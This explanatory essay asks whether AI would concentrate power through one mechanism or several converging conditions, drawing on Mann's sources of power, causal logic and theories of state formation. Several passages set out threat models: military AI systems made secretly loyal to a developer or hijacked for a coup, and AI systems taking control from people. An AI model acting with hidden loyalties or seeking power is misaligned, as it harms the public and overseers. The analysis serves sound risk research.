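# How AI Could Concentrate Power: One Dominant Mechanism or Several Converging Conditions

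## What concentration of power means

Power becomes concentrated when control over a society, whether through wealth, public office, armed force or information, moves from many people to a few. Monopolies and dictatorships are familiar examples. A number of researchers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power much further than any ruler or company has, because AI systems may come to do the work that rulers and owners have always needed other people to do. They disagree about how this would happen. Some expect a single process to cause nearly all of the concentration, such as a coup with AI-controlled weapons or one company's AI pulling far ahead of everyone else's. Others think several conditions would have to occur together, each making the others more likely.

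### Power and its four sources

The German sociologist Max Weber understood power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this for AI by treating power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. This broader definition also covers cases where an actor meets no resistance, because nobody has noticed what it is doing or because everybody has come to rely on its services, as happens in several of the AI scenarios.

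In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann describes power as the capacity to get others to do what they would otherwise not do. He distinguishes distributive power, which is power over other people, from collective power, which people gain jointly by cooperating. Most relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but also need each other to earn a living. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, when more productive farms and factories let the world's population rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. AI could likewise raise humanity's collective power while leaving nearly all the distributive power with a few people, so fast economic growth would not by itself be evidence for or against concentration.

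Mann traces power to four sources. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual; churches and nationalist movements have relied on it. Economic power comes from control over how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the state's regulation of a territory.

Most theorists treat armies as part of the state. Mann treats them as separate, which Ralph Schroeder calls contentious in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann. G. William Domhoff gives Mann's reasons in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later states did not control every armed force on their own territory, and some armies conquered without a state behind them. Even an army that officially answers to a government can overthrow it, so any discussion of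 coups should distinguish between the two.

One source of power, such as wealth, can turn into another, such as military force. From about the twelfth century, European merchants who traded over longer distances needed protection from bandits and petty rulers, and according to Domhoff they lent kings the money to raise larger armies. The kings' wars then opened new markets to the merchants. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which changes from one form to another, with no form more basic than the others.

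The sources can also stay in separate hands for centuries. In medieval Europe the Church held ideological authority across borders, feudal lords dominated the peasantry with their own armed men, and merchants ran their affairs with considerable independence. Kings did little, and Mann estimates that as late as 1505 the functions of the state took up less than one per cent of national wealth. Domhoff contrasts this, in sweeping terms, with China, where he says the state controlled religion, trade and organised violence, so whoever seized the state gained control of all three.

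Mann concludes that no single source of power, such as the economy or the military, can determine the overall structure of a society, though Domhoff adds that one or two of the four usually dominate. Mann's conclusion is a generalisation from history, and AI does not fit it neatly. Companies sell AI as a product, armies can use it as a weapon, ministries can use it in administration, and millions of people ask it what to believe. A group that controlled the best AI might draw on all four sources at once without having won each separately.

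### How power is spread today

Power is unequal now, but no one is close to holding most of it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. The United States, the largest economy, comes out slightly above a quarter on some counts. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, at $680 billion against a world output of $110 trillion, or roughly 0.6%. Even that overstates its share, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while world output counts only the value that each firm adds.

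The trend in political power looks less reassuring. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The democracies hold 26% of the world's people, about 2.2 billion, down from 50% in 2005. Over the same period, the share living in liberal democracies, where the legislature and the courts also restrain the government and the law protects equal civil liberties, fell from 17% to 7%, or 0.6 billion people. Our World in Data reports the same decline in numbers of people, from 1.2 billion in 2012 to 0.6 billion.

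Headcounts of this sort exaggerate the movement somewhat, because a large country's whole population changes category at once. India alone accounts for 1.4 billion of the people whom Our World in Data lists as having lost democratic rights. V-Dem's continuous index, which experts score country by country, has fallen by 30% from its 2003 peak when Nord and colleagues weight it by population, and by 10% from its 2012 peak when every country counts equally. Democracy has declined on all of these measures. Any effect AI has on the distribution of power will come in a world where the checks on rulers (laws and elections, rival force and wealth, access to true information) have already weakened in many countries.

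The chips and computing capacity that AI runs on are in far fewer hands than output or votes. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these shares belong to different companies at different points in one supply chain, and the companies depend on each other. For example, Nvidia needs TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC needs buyers such as Nvidia.

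Persuasion and skilled work are the two abilities of late-2026 AI systems that bear most directly on concentration of power. A UK government study found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers and persuaders. It is less clear how far AI can replace skilled workers. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies are aiming for AI that is cheaper and better than people at most or all tasks. Several of their chief executives expect general human-level AI within a few years, while AI researchers in one survey put even odds on machines being able to do every human task by 2047. Access to such systems is also uneven, since companies already use some models that they have not released to the public, according to 80,000 Hours.

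### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power that severely disempowers a majority of people. The disempowerment must also become entrenched, in a self-sustaining order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Acquisition can result from uneven access to AI models. This gap may grow gradually, open suddenly if AI begins to improve itself quickly in one laboratory, or appear instantly if someone steals or commandeers the systems. Acquisition can also result from uneven access to chips and data centres. Or everyone may have similar AI, but one actor, such as a government with a large security service, may be better placed to benefit from it. Stead and Hobbs then list political, economic, military and epistemic forms of disempowerment (epistemic meaning control over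 what people know and believe), which correspond closely to Mann's four sources. For entrenchment, they consider what has ended rulers' power in the past, such as death, revolt by colleagues, dependence on workers and soldiers, and pressure from rivals abroad, and ask which of these AI might remove.

The definition requires only *sufficient* power to disempower a majority, but Stead and Hobbs say in their commentary that the actor needs to use it. A group that could strip everyone else of influence but has so far chosen not to would meet the definition but not this added condition. The definition is the better guide, because people who keep their influence only through the group's restraint have no means of contesting a later decision to take it away. Extreme power concentration therefore means that a small group holds enough power to disempower most people in a way that cannot be contested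 or reversed.

Nvidia has a near-monopoly on AI chips and has acquired a great deal of economic power, since most of what buyers spend on these chips goes to it. But higher chip prices do not take away most people's votes, jobs or freedom to speak, and Nvidia's dominant market share does not stop a legislature from taxing it, a court from breaking it up or a competitor from designing a better chip. So a monopoly normally meets only the acquisition criterion. That would change if a company supplied AI on which governments, industries and essential services all depended, and used that position to dictate terms to them. Stead and Hobbs take this possibility seriously.

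An ordinary dictatorship is harder to classify. The dictator has acquired power, and most of his subjects have no say in how he uses it. If "a majority of people" means a majority of the country, he also meets the disempowerment criterion. Stead and Hobbs seem to mean a majority of the world, since they write of global disempowerment, and no existing regime meets that standard. The stronger reason for excluding dictatorships is that they may not be entrenched, and the severity of a regime's crimes is a poor guide to whether it is. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, about as complete a disempowerment as there has been, but lost power within weeks of a Vietnamese invasion.

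Dictators are exposed in this way partly because they govern through other people. Schroeder, following Mann, distinguishes a state's despotic power over society from its infrastructural power, its capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions there. Absolutist monarchs had plenty of despotic power but little infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both, but their infrastructural power depended on officials, police, soldiers and party members, any of whom could stall and some of whom could plot against the leader. Every dictator so far has had a ruling coalition, meaning the people whose active cooperation a leader needs to take and keep power.

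The only examples of a world ruled by a few people through AI are fictional. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a single council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and AI companies pay most federal taxes. By 2035 the systems of Apex and one other company draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news that reaches the public and the other council members. The executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because their systems already shape its decisions.

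This story clearly involves acquisition and disempowerment, because people cannot oppose what they cannot find out about. Entrenchment has to be argued for. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why such an order would be hard to undo: people whose labour and military service nobody needs cannot strike or revolt effectively; AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death; and a single global power would have no foreign enemies. Each reason depends on something that has not happened, and the last requires that one country has already beaten all the others. It takes a long time to confirm that something is irreversible, so in practice an observer would have to judge entrenchment by whether the ordinary ways of removing a ruler still work.

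80,000 Hours uses a stricter definition than Stead and Hobbs do. It considers power extremely concentrated when a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. No institution has that much power today, not even the world's most powerful government. A successful coup in one country, even with AI, would therefore be a step towards extreme concentration but might still fall far short of it.

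### Human rulers, AI rulers and no one in charge

People could lose power to AI systems instead of to other people, and this could happen without anyone planning it. Hadshar sorts the possibilities into four cases, based on who ends up with the power and whether they sought it.

| | People hold the power | AI systems hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A head of state or company uses AI to seize control of a government | AI systems pursue goals of their own and take control from people |
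| **Emergent** | Automation moves nearly all income and influence to the owners of AI, though none of them set out to rule | People hand over one decision after another until they no longer steer the outcome |

The case at the lower right is the core of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, but the term also covers the possibility that the same drift could disempower most people and leave a few in power. Deliberate seizures by AI systems are usually called AI takeover. Hadshar limits the 80,000 Hours analysis to power held by humans because, she says, some of the dynamics are specific to human actors. She does not claim that rule by a few people would be clearly better or worse than rule by machines.

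Deliberate concentration of power can be gradual. An elected leader can dismantle the courts and the press on purpose over ten years, while an unplanned collapse in people's ability to tell true from false might happen much faster. Humans could also lose control without power becoming concentrated. If a great many AI systems with different aims came to run the economy between them, humans would have lost power, but no small group would have gained it.

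Hadshar expects many real scenarios to mix human and AI power, so they may not fit neatly under one column heading. For example, a ruler who replaces his generals and ministers with AI systems no longer has to fear the generals, but he depends on systems whose advice he may be unable to check. He holds more power than any previous dictator if the systems do what he wants, but if they don't, he may find out only after everyone else has.

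## What it would mean for one mechanism to be enough

Researchers who expect AI to concentrate power disagree about whether a single process would be enough, and they do not always mean the same thing by "enough". Someone who calls an AI-assisted coup the main danger may think that a coup would concentrate power on its own, or only that a coup is more likely than the alternatives. These claims differ because a coup could be certain to concentrate power if it happened and still be very unlikely to happen.

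Some of the confusion comes from treating everything that precedes an outcome as the same kind of cause. A mechanism is a causal process that moves power from many people to a few and can be described step by step. A precondition is a condition that must hold before the mechanism can work. A trigger is the event that starts the process at a particular moment. In a military coup, the mechanism is the seizure of power, in which armed units occupy government buildings, other units stay in their barracks, and officials start to obey the plotters. One precondition is that the plotters command some troops. The trigger might be a disputed election, which people may remember as the cause because it happened last. But a disputed election may lead only to a recount in a country whose officers don't want to rule.

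### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur, and a sufficient condition brings about the outcome without further conditions. Much of what people call a cause is neither. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have produced a fire without the short circuit.

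Mackie's name for a cause of this kind is an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. If A is the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler, then the set ABC guarantees a fire and has no part to spare. Other sets would do the same, such as D, E and F for a lit stove, a clumsy visitor and a curtain within reach. The house catches fire if and only if at least one set is complete:

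(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or …

Equifinality means that several routes can lead to the same outcome. A condition that is part of every route, as oxygen is for house fires, is necessary for that outcome.

Coups have the same structure. 80,000 Hours describes three ways in which one actor might gain control of enough military AI systems to overthrow a government. The armed forces might train the systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, a developer might make them secretly loyal to itself, or a hacker might take over many of them at once. None of these is necessary, because either of the others would do. None is sufficient either, because the military must also rely on AI enough for control of it to matter, and the forces outside the plotters' control must lose or stand aside. Written like the formula for the fire, an automated coup requires:

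(obedience to one official or secret loyalty or hacking) and heavy military use of AI and no effective resistance

Secret loyalty is therefore an INUS condition of an automated coup, while heavy military use of AI is a necessary one, though not for coups in general, since human soldiers have carried out many. Better protection against hackers would leave two routes open, whereas limiting how much force the military entrusts to AI could close all three. The limit might have to be strict because, according to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

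Mackie also points out that a question about causes is incomplete until someone says what is being taken for granted. "What causes influenza?" can mean why human beings catch it at all, or why only some people exposed to the virus catch it. The virus can't be the answer to the second question, because everyone being compared was exposed to it. Arguments about AI have the same ambiguity. A researcher who takes very capable AI for granted will look for the cause of concentrated power in weak courts or disloyal armies, while one who takes weak courts for granted will name the AI. They may agree about every step of the process and still name different causes.

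### Four claims that are easy to confuse

One mechanism is enough if, once its preconditions are met, it would lead to extreme power concentration without any other mechanism. People often confuse this claim with three others.

| Claim | Applied to coups | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism suffices | An AI-assisted coup would lead to extreme concentration without any other mechanism | A plausible case in which the coup succeeds but others can still limit or remove its leaders |
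| One mechanism is the likeliest | Coups account for more of the risk than any other route | A higher estimate for another route |
| Several routes each suffice | A coup, a runaway lead in AI or the loss of workers' bargaining power could each do it alone | An argument that at most one of them could |
| Several conditions must hold together | A coup would not lead to extreme concentration unless, for example, its leaders also controlled information and no longer needed workers | A plausible case in which one of the conditions is missing and power still becomes extremely concentrated |

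Even the most likely mechanism may be improbable. If coups had a 2% chance of producing extreme concentration and every alternative had less than 1%, coups would be the most likely route, but extreme concentration would probably not happen. Knowing that a mechanism would be enough on its own also doesn't tell us how likely it is to occur.

The word "multi-causal" can mean either that any one of several routes is enough to concentrate power or that several conditions must hold together. To prevent that outcome, a government would have to block every route in the first case but only one condition in the second.

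80,000 Hours names three dynamics that could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces that make some actors enormously rich, and interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate. It thinks one of these might be enough alone, though it doubts that interference with understanding could be. It worries most about the combination, because each dynamic makes the others easier. For example, great wealth buys political influence, which helps someone prepare a power grab. But a coup may not require everything that makes it easier, so the claim that the dynamics reinforce each other is weaker than the claim that they must occur together. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. The history of states and coups offers a partial test of such disagreements.

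Whether one mechanism is enough may also depend on whether the goal is to acquire power or to entrench it. A would-be ruler can acquire power by any one route that works, but to entrench it he has to close every ordinary way of removing him. If even one stays open, it can end his rule, as foreign invasion did for the Khmer Rouge. A coup could therefore be enough to acquire power but fall well short of entrenching it. The loss of workers' bargaining power might not put any particular person in charge, but it would remove one way of ousting whoever held power.

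A few proposed mechanisms would both concentrate power and keep it concentrated. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a company or country keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows faster than the rest of the world until it owns over 99% of all resources. That wealth might also let it keep challengers out. This is perhaps the clearest candidate for a single sufficient mechanism, but it depends on the monopoly lasting, and 80,000 Hours lists it among routes it calls quite speculative.

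### How much the causal structure matters

Suppose that three conditions bear on whether power becomes extremely concentrated, that each has a 30% chance of occurring, and that they are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the chances of the others. These numbers are invented. If all three conditions must hold together, the probability of the outcome is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

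If any one of them is enough, the outcome fails to occur only when all three are absent, so its probability is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, or 65.7%.

The second result is about 24 times the first, although both use the same estimate for every condition. Mixed structures fall in between. If one condition is necessary and at least one of the other two must also hold, the probability is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or 15.3%.

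Whether all three conditions are required or any one is enough makes the largest proportional difference when each condition is improbable. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 0.1% when all are required and 27.1% when any one is enough, a 271-fold difference. At 80% each, the probabilities are 51.2% and 99.2%, which differ by less than a factor of two. These figures rest on the strong assumption that the conditions are independent. If one development made all three likelier at once, the results for "all" and "any" would move closer together.

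In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying every risk factor into a single score, because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. That makes sense only if the outcome cannot happen without that factor, which they think an author has to justify separately for each pathway. For instance, a malicious user might still do great harm with AI that cannot act autonomously. Sienicki and Sienicki also refuse to treat the pathways as independent or mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities is no more reliable. Adding the three invented probabilities gives 90% instead of 65.7%, because addition counts a case more than once when two or three conditions occur together.

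### Stories that sound too likely and sums that come out too low

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two events together to be likelier than one of them alone. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination must be less likely, since relations could also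 be suspended without an invasion, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and so made it easier to imagine.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with the story of Apex AI and its three seats on a nine-member council. Each added date or percentage makes the story more vivid but less probable. 80,000 Hours calls it very stylised and says that events could go in many other ways. A reader who rejects one detail, such as the council, has learned little about how likely extreme concentration of power is by other routes.

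Breaking an outcome into steps can produce the opposite error. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each, which comes to 1.6%, and reported an estimate of 2%. Trump won, and Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*). One failure proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes at length the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

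Yudkowsky identifies three problems with estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. People use the probability each step had at the outset instead of its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, a candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than he looked beforehand. People also overlook alternative routes and treat optional steps as required. And they tend to give every step a middling probability, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any outcome look extremely unlikely.

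Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and saw only one main route to success. He defends the method in general because it makes people think through the steps, and he says it does fairly well at estimating how many people will complete a conversion funnel, such as the steps that lead to a sale. That example lends less support to forecasts about AI, because a company can measure how many customers it loses at each stage, but there is no record of coups by military AI. Kaufman also concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and then fully adjust one's expectations for the next.

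Estimates can differ widely even when each step is properly conditioned on the earlier ones. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, using six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. One critic, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, still expects the total to be biased downwards because the argument is split into six claims that must all be true. Carlsmith also gives a three-premise version, which yields about 5%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put those three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He thought even that was somewhat too low, partly because catastrophe could also happen without all three being true. Most of this 15-fold gap comes from different beliefs about AI, which can't be resolved by changing how the probabilities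 are combined.

Someone who judges a single detailed scenario by overall impression risks the conjunction fallacy, and someone who multiplies estimates for a list of steps risks the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing alternative routes can distort estimates in either direction. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports that people judge an outcome more likely when a description divides it into its components, and less likely when the description divides up the alternative instead. An author who lists ten routes to concentrated power can therefore expect higher estimates than one who lists ten ways society might resist. But *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reports that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, though it cannot be. Someone estimating the risk can try both framings and treat a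 large difference between the answers as a sign that at least one is wrong.

### Comparing scenarios claim by claim

Published scenarios of AI's future usually follow one path, which makes it hard to see where two of them diverge. For example, *AI 2027* assumes that whoever leads in AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage. That assumption looks weaker if governments and businesses adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it, but a reader may not notice how much the story depends on the speed of adoption.

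To make such assumptions visible, *Causal Power* (Compact Institute, 2026) proposes breaking scenarios into "atomic" claims, the smallest statements that someone could dispute separately. For example, it splits "humans remain in the loop" into five claims: a person is part of the decision chain, receives the information needed to judge the decision, has time to act on it, has the authority to refuse, and can change the outcome by refusing. Human oversight needs all five, so the failure of any one defeats it. An opponent can likewise defeat any safeguard that has several joint requirements by undermining just one of them.

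The institute would then reword vague claims so that events can prove them true or false. Instead of claiming that "AI can replace most human workers", it suggests asking whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete without assistance more than 80% of a named set of tasks that take human experts over a week. A map of the causal links between claims would show where scenarios diverge and which observations would help tell them apart. It could also expose the assumptions behind a policy. For instance, a government that nationalises AI laboratories assumes that AI is concentrated enough for it to take control. The institute warns that an intervention that works under one account of the danger could do harm under another.

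This should help against the conjunction fallacy, because readers would have to judge the details of a story one at a time. It could also lead to the multiple-stage fallacy. The institute considers a claim atomic if a person could give it a single confidence estimate without accepting any other claim. Such estimates help locate a disagreement, but multiplying them would ignore what the earlier steps imply about the later ones. The map would need separate estimates for its links, and would have to show whether the claims leading to an outcome are alternatives or are all required. The institute cautions that a tidy set of causal pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, and that deciding where to stop dividing a claim is a matter of judgement. It plans to build four or five full maps with help from the people who wrote the scenarios, who may not agree on which claims are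 alternatives and which are required together.

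## How states formed: single-cause theories and the evidence

For most of human history, nobody ruled more than a village or a band. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) dates the first unions of villages to perhaps 5000 BCE and the first state to around 4000 BCE. It defines a state as an independent political unit of many communities whose central government can collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws. States formed independently in several parts of the world and concentrated power each time, so they offer a test of whether a single cause can be enough to concentrate power.

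Theories of how states formed are either cooperative or coercive. In cooperative theories, people give up some independence because a government can do something for them that they cannot do separately. In coercive theories, a stronger group subdues a weaker one and sets up a government to keep taking its labour or crops.

### Irrigation

The historian Karl Wittfogel set out the best-known cooperative theory in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). A village in a dry region could dig its own ditches but could not control a large river. Farmers who wanted more water had to pool their labour under someone's direction, and the officials who planned the canals and called up the workers became the government. Wittfogel thought that such governments began with the farmers' consent but then turned despotic.

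Carneiro objects that in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico, three of Wittfogel's own examples, archaeologists found that fully developed states existed well before large-scale irrigation. He quotes the sinologist Jacques Gernet, who thought that in China the state came first and its large, trained armies supplied the labour for the great waterworks.

The second half of Wittfogel's theory has somewhat more support. Societies that historically depended on irrigation tend to be more autocratic today, according to research reviewed in *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023). But this is a correlation across places that differ in many other ways, and it provides little evidence about how their first governments arose.

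### War without an escape route

Carneiro finds no case in history of independent communities giving up their sovereignty without outside pressure, and concludes that force created the state. But he calls war necessary rather than sufficient, because people have fought in many places where no state emerged. He looks for the missing conditions by comparing the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru.

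Amazonian villages fought often, mostly to take revenge, capture women or gain prestige. Forest suitable for farming was plentiful, and even in the more crowded areas villages were 10 or 15 miles apart. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and live about as well as before. The winners had no way to stop it, so they rarely tried to demand tribute. War therefore spread people out and kept their villages independent.

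On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in some 78 short, narrow valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As villages multiplied, they filled the good land and then fought over it. The losers had nowhere to go. Those the victors allowed to stay had to grow more food to pay tribute, or accept direct rule. Victorious villages became chiefdoms, chiefdoms conquered each other until one controlled the valley, and the strongest valleys conquered the rest. Successful warriors became the administrators and the upper class. Carneiro admits that he inferred this sequence, though he considers it consistent with the archaeology.

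Carneiro's supposedly single cause is thus a set of conditions that must hold together: farming, a population large enough to fill the land, war over that land, and no escape. He soon had to add alternatives to the last of these. Chiefs ruled many villages along the Amazon itself, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. Carneiro explains this by the quality of the riverbank, where yearly floods left fertile silt, so that defeated villages would rather submit than lose access to it. He also borrows an idea from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, that neighbours can block escape as effectively as mountains. Written like Mackie's formula for the house fire, the full theory is:

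farming and pressure on land and war over land and (natural barriers or unusually rich land or crowding by neighbours)

The additions let the theory cover northern China and the Maya lowlands, which have no sharp natural boundaries. They also weaken it, since crowding can occur almost anywhere population grows. Chagnon's evidence came from the Yanomamö, some 10,000 people living in open rainforest. Villages at the centre of their territory were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than those at the edge. But every village was still independent, so crowding had strengthened leaders without producing a state.

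Carneiro later proposed a way for simple chiefdoms, though not states, to arise without wars of conquest. In *Circumscription Theory*, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev conclude from cross-cultural data that this process does not require enclosed land either.

### Crops that a ruler can take

An older theory holds that farming led to states by producing more food than farmers needed, which freed others to become craftsmen, priests and rulers. Carneiro points out that Amazonian farmers could have grown a surplus but did not until European settlers offered to trade for it. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that how much food people grow matters less than whether somebody else can take it.

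Farmers harvest wheat, rice or maize in a short season and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Farmers can leave cassava in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. People living on root crops might therefore eat well without supporting a ruler. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops a "curse of plenty" because they held back states and economic development, but these crops also protected people who preferred not to have a ruler.

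Rulers may have made their subjects plant grain, so a correlation between grain and hierarchy would not show which caused the other. Mayshar and colleagues therefore look at how much better the local land and climate suit cereals than tubers, a difference no ruler chose. They found that hierarchy was more likely to develop where cereals had a greater advantage, but found no similar effect for the land's overall productivity. *The Origin of the State* also claims that societies living on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. These findings are good evidence that abundance alone does not produce rulers, but weaker evidence that grain alone does, because even when a crop is easy to seize, someone must still be strong enough to take it.

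The political scientist James Scott makes a similar argument about grain in *Against the Grain* (2017). In his earlier book, *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that many communities in the highlands from Vietnam to north-eastern India descended from people who had left the rice-growing kingdoms of the valleys to avoid taxes, forced labour, conscription and slavery. They farmed scattered plots, grew root crops that a passing army could not easily find or carry off, and avoided permanent chiefs. Valley rulers had more land than people to work it, so they raided the hills for captives and tried to keep their own subjects close to the rice fields.

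Few of these communities left written records, so it is hard to tell people who fled a state from people who had always lived in the hills. It is better established that a valley king's power weakened with distance and on steep ground, and that his subjects could limit what he took by leaving. According to Scott, these limits lasted until modern roads, railways and aircraft let governments reach the highlands in the twentieth century.

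### War and taxes in Europe

The sociologist Charles Tilly also emphasised war, but he was explaining how existing European states became so much stronger. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) he argued that a ruler with armed rivals had to pay for an army. He needed taxes or loans to do so, and assessors, courts and a treasury to collect the taxes. These offices outlasted the war and made a larger one possible. Rulers who could not keep up lost their territory to stronger rivals.

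Tilly thought that war distributed power differently from place to place, depending on who held what the ruler needed. Where there was little trade, as in Russia, rulers forced the countryside to provide men and supplies, and built large bureaucracies to do it. In Venice and the Dutch Republic, rulers depended on loans from merchants, who kept much of the control. France and England combined the two methods and eventually fielded stronger armies than states that relied mainly on one.

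War could also force rulers to share power. People who supplied money or soldiers could demand something in return, such as a parliament with the power to refuse taxes. Mass armies later strengthened the case for extending the vote. A state could therefore become far more capable of governing while its ruler had less freedom to do as he liked.

### Testing the theories on hundreds of societies

Historians can find an example to support each of these theories. A group of researchers built the Seshat databank to compare the theories on a sample chosen in advance. They divided the world into ten regions and picked three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For every independent society in those areas, they recorded the same kinds of facts every hundred years, starting as early as 9600 BCE in some cases.

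Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used 414 of these societies in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, specialised officials, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to look for a single scale that could stand in for many measurements. For example, children's heights, weights and shoe sizes rise together, so one number for "bigness" would capture most of the differences in all three.

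The nine characteristics also rose together. The correlations between them ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, and one scale accounted for 77.2% of the variation. The researchers then left out one world region at a time and tried to predict its societies' characteristics from relationships found in the others. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median result ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The predictions tended to be worst where there were few societies to predict.

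A single scale does not imply a single cause, and it may not even be the best description of the data. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 societies from a revised version of the data and found two broad types with five smaller groups inside them.

Polities also score higher on the scale for size, officials, roads and writing, which are closer to Mann's collective power and to a state's capacity to carry out decisions than to concentrated power. A large republic with independent courts and an empire ruled by one man could get similar scores. Hierarchical complexity comes closest to measuring concentration, but it counts levels in a chain of command, and a ruler may find it harder to control an official in a long chain than a village headman in a short one.

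Missing evidence can also change a study's conclusions. In 2019 several researchers from the Seshat databank reported in *Nature* that large, complex societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Bret Beheim and other critics found that the analysis had treated missing information about a society's beliefs as evidence that its people had no such gods. The conclusion depended on that choice, and the researchers retracted the paper in 2021. A new analysis, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), concluded that war, supported by available resources, was a common cause of both complexity and moralising religion, and that neither had directly produced the other.

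Early societies without writing leave gaps in the evidence for any study of the first states. The main Seshat studies now fill each gap repeatedly with different plausible values and check whether the results hold. This is much better than treating a missing record as proof that something was absent, but the plausible values still come from societies that left better records.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct comparison of the theories, covering 373 societies in 35 areas. The researchers tested 17 possible drivers, including irrigation, grain, markets, class divisions, human sacrifice and military technology, in more than 100,000 combinations. They measured how well each combination predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later, given what these already were. Their scoring penalised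 extra drivers, so that a combination could not score well merely by including enough of them to fit chance patterns in the data.

The strongest predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. The general sophistication of a society's military technology, the productivity of its farming and the number of centuries since farming began also improved the prediction. Irrigation, grain and the other candidates had weak or inconsistent effects.

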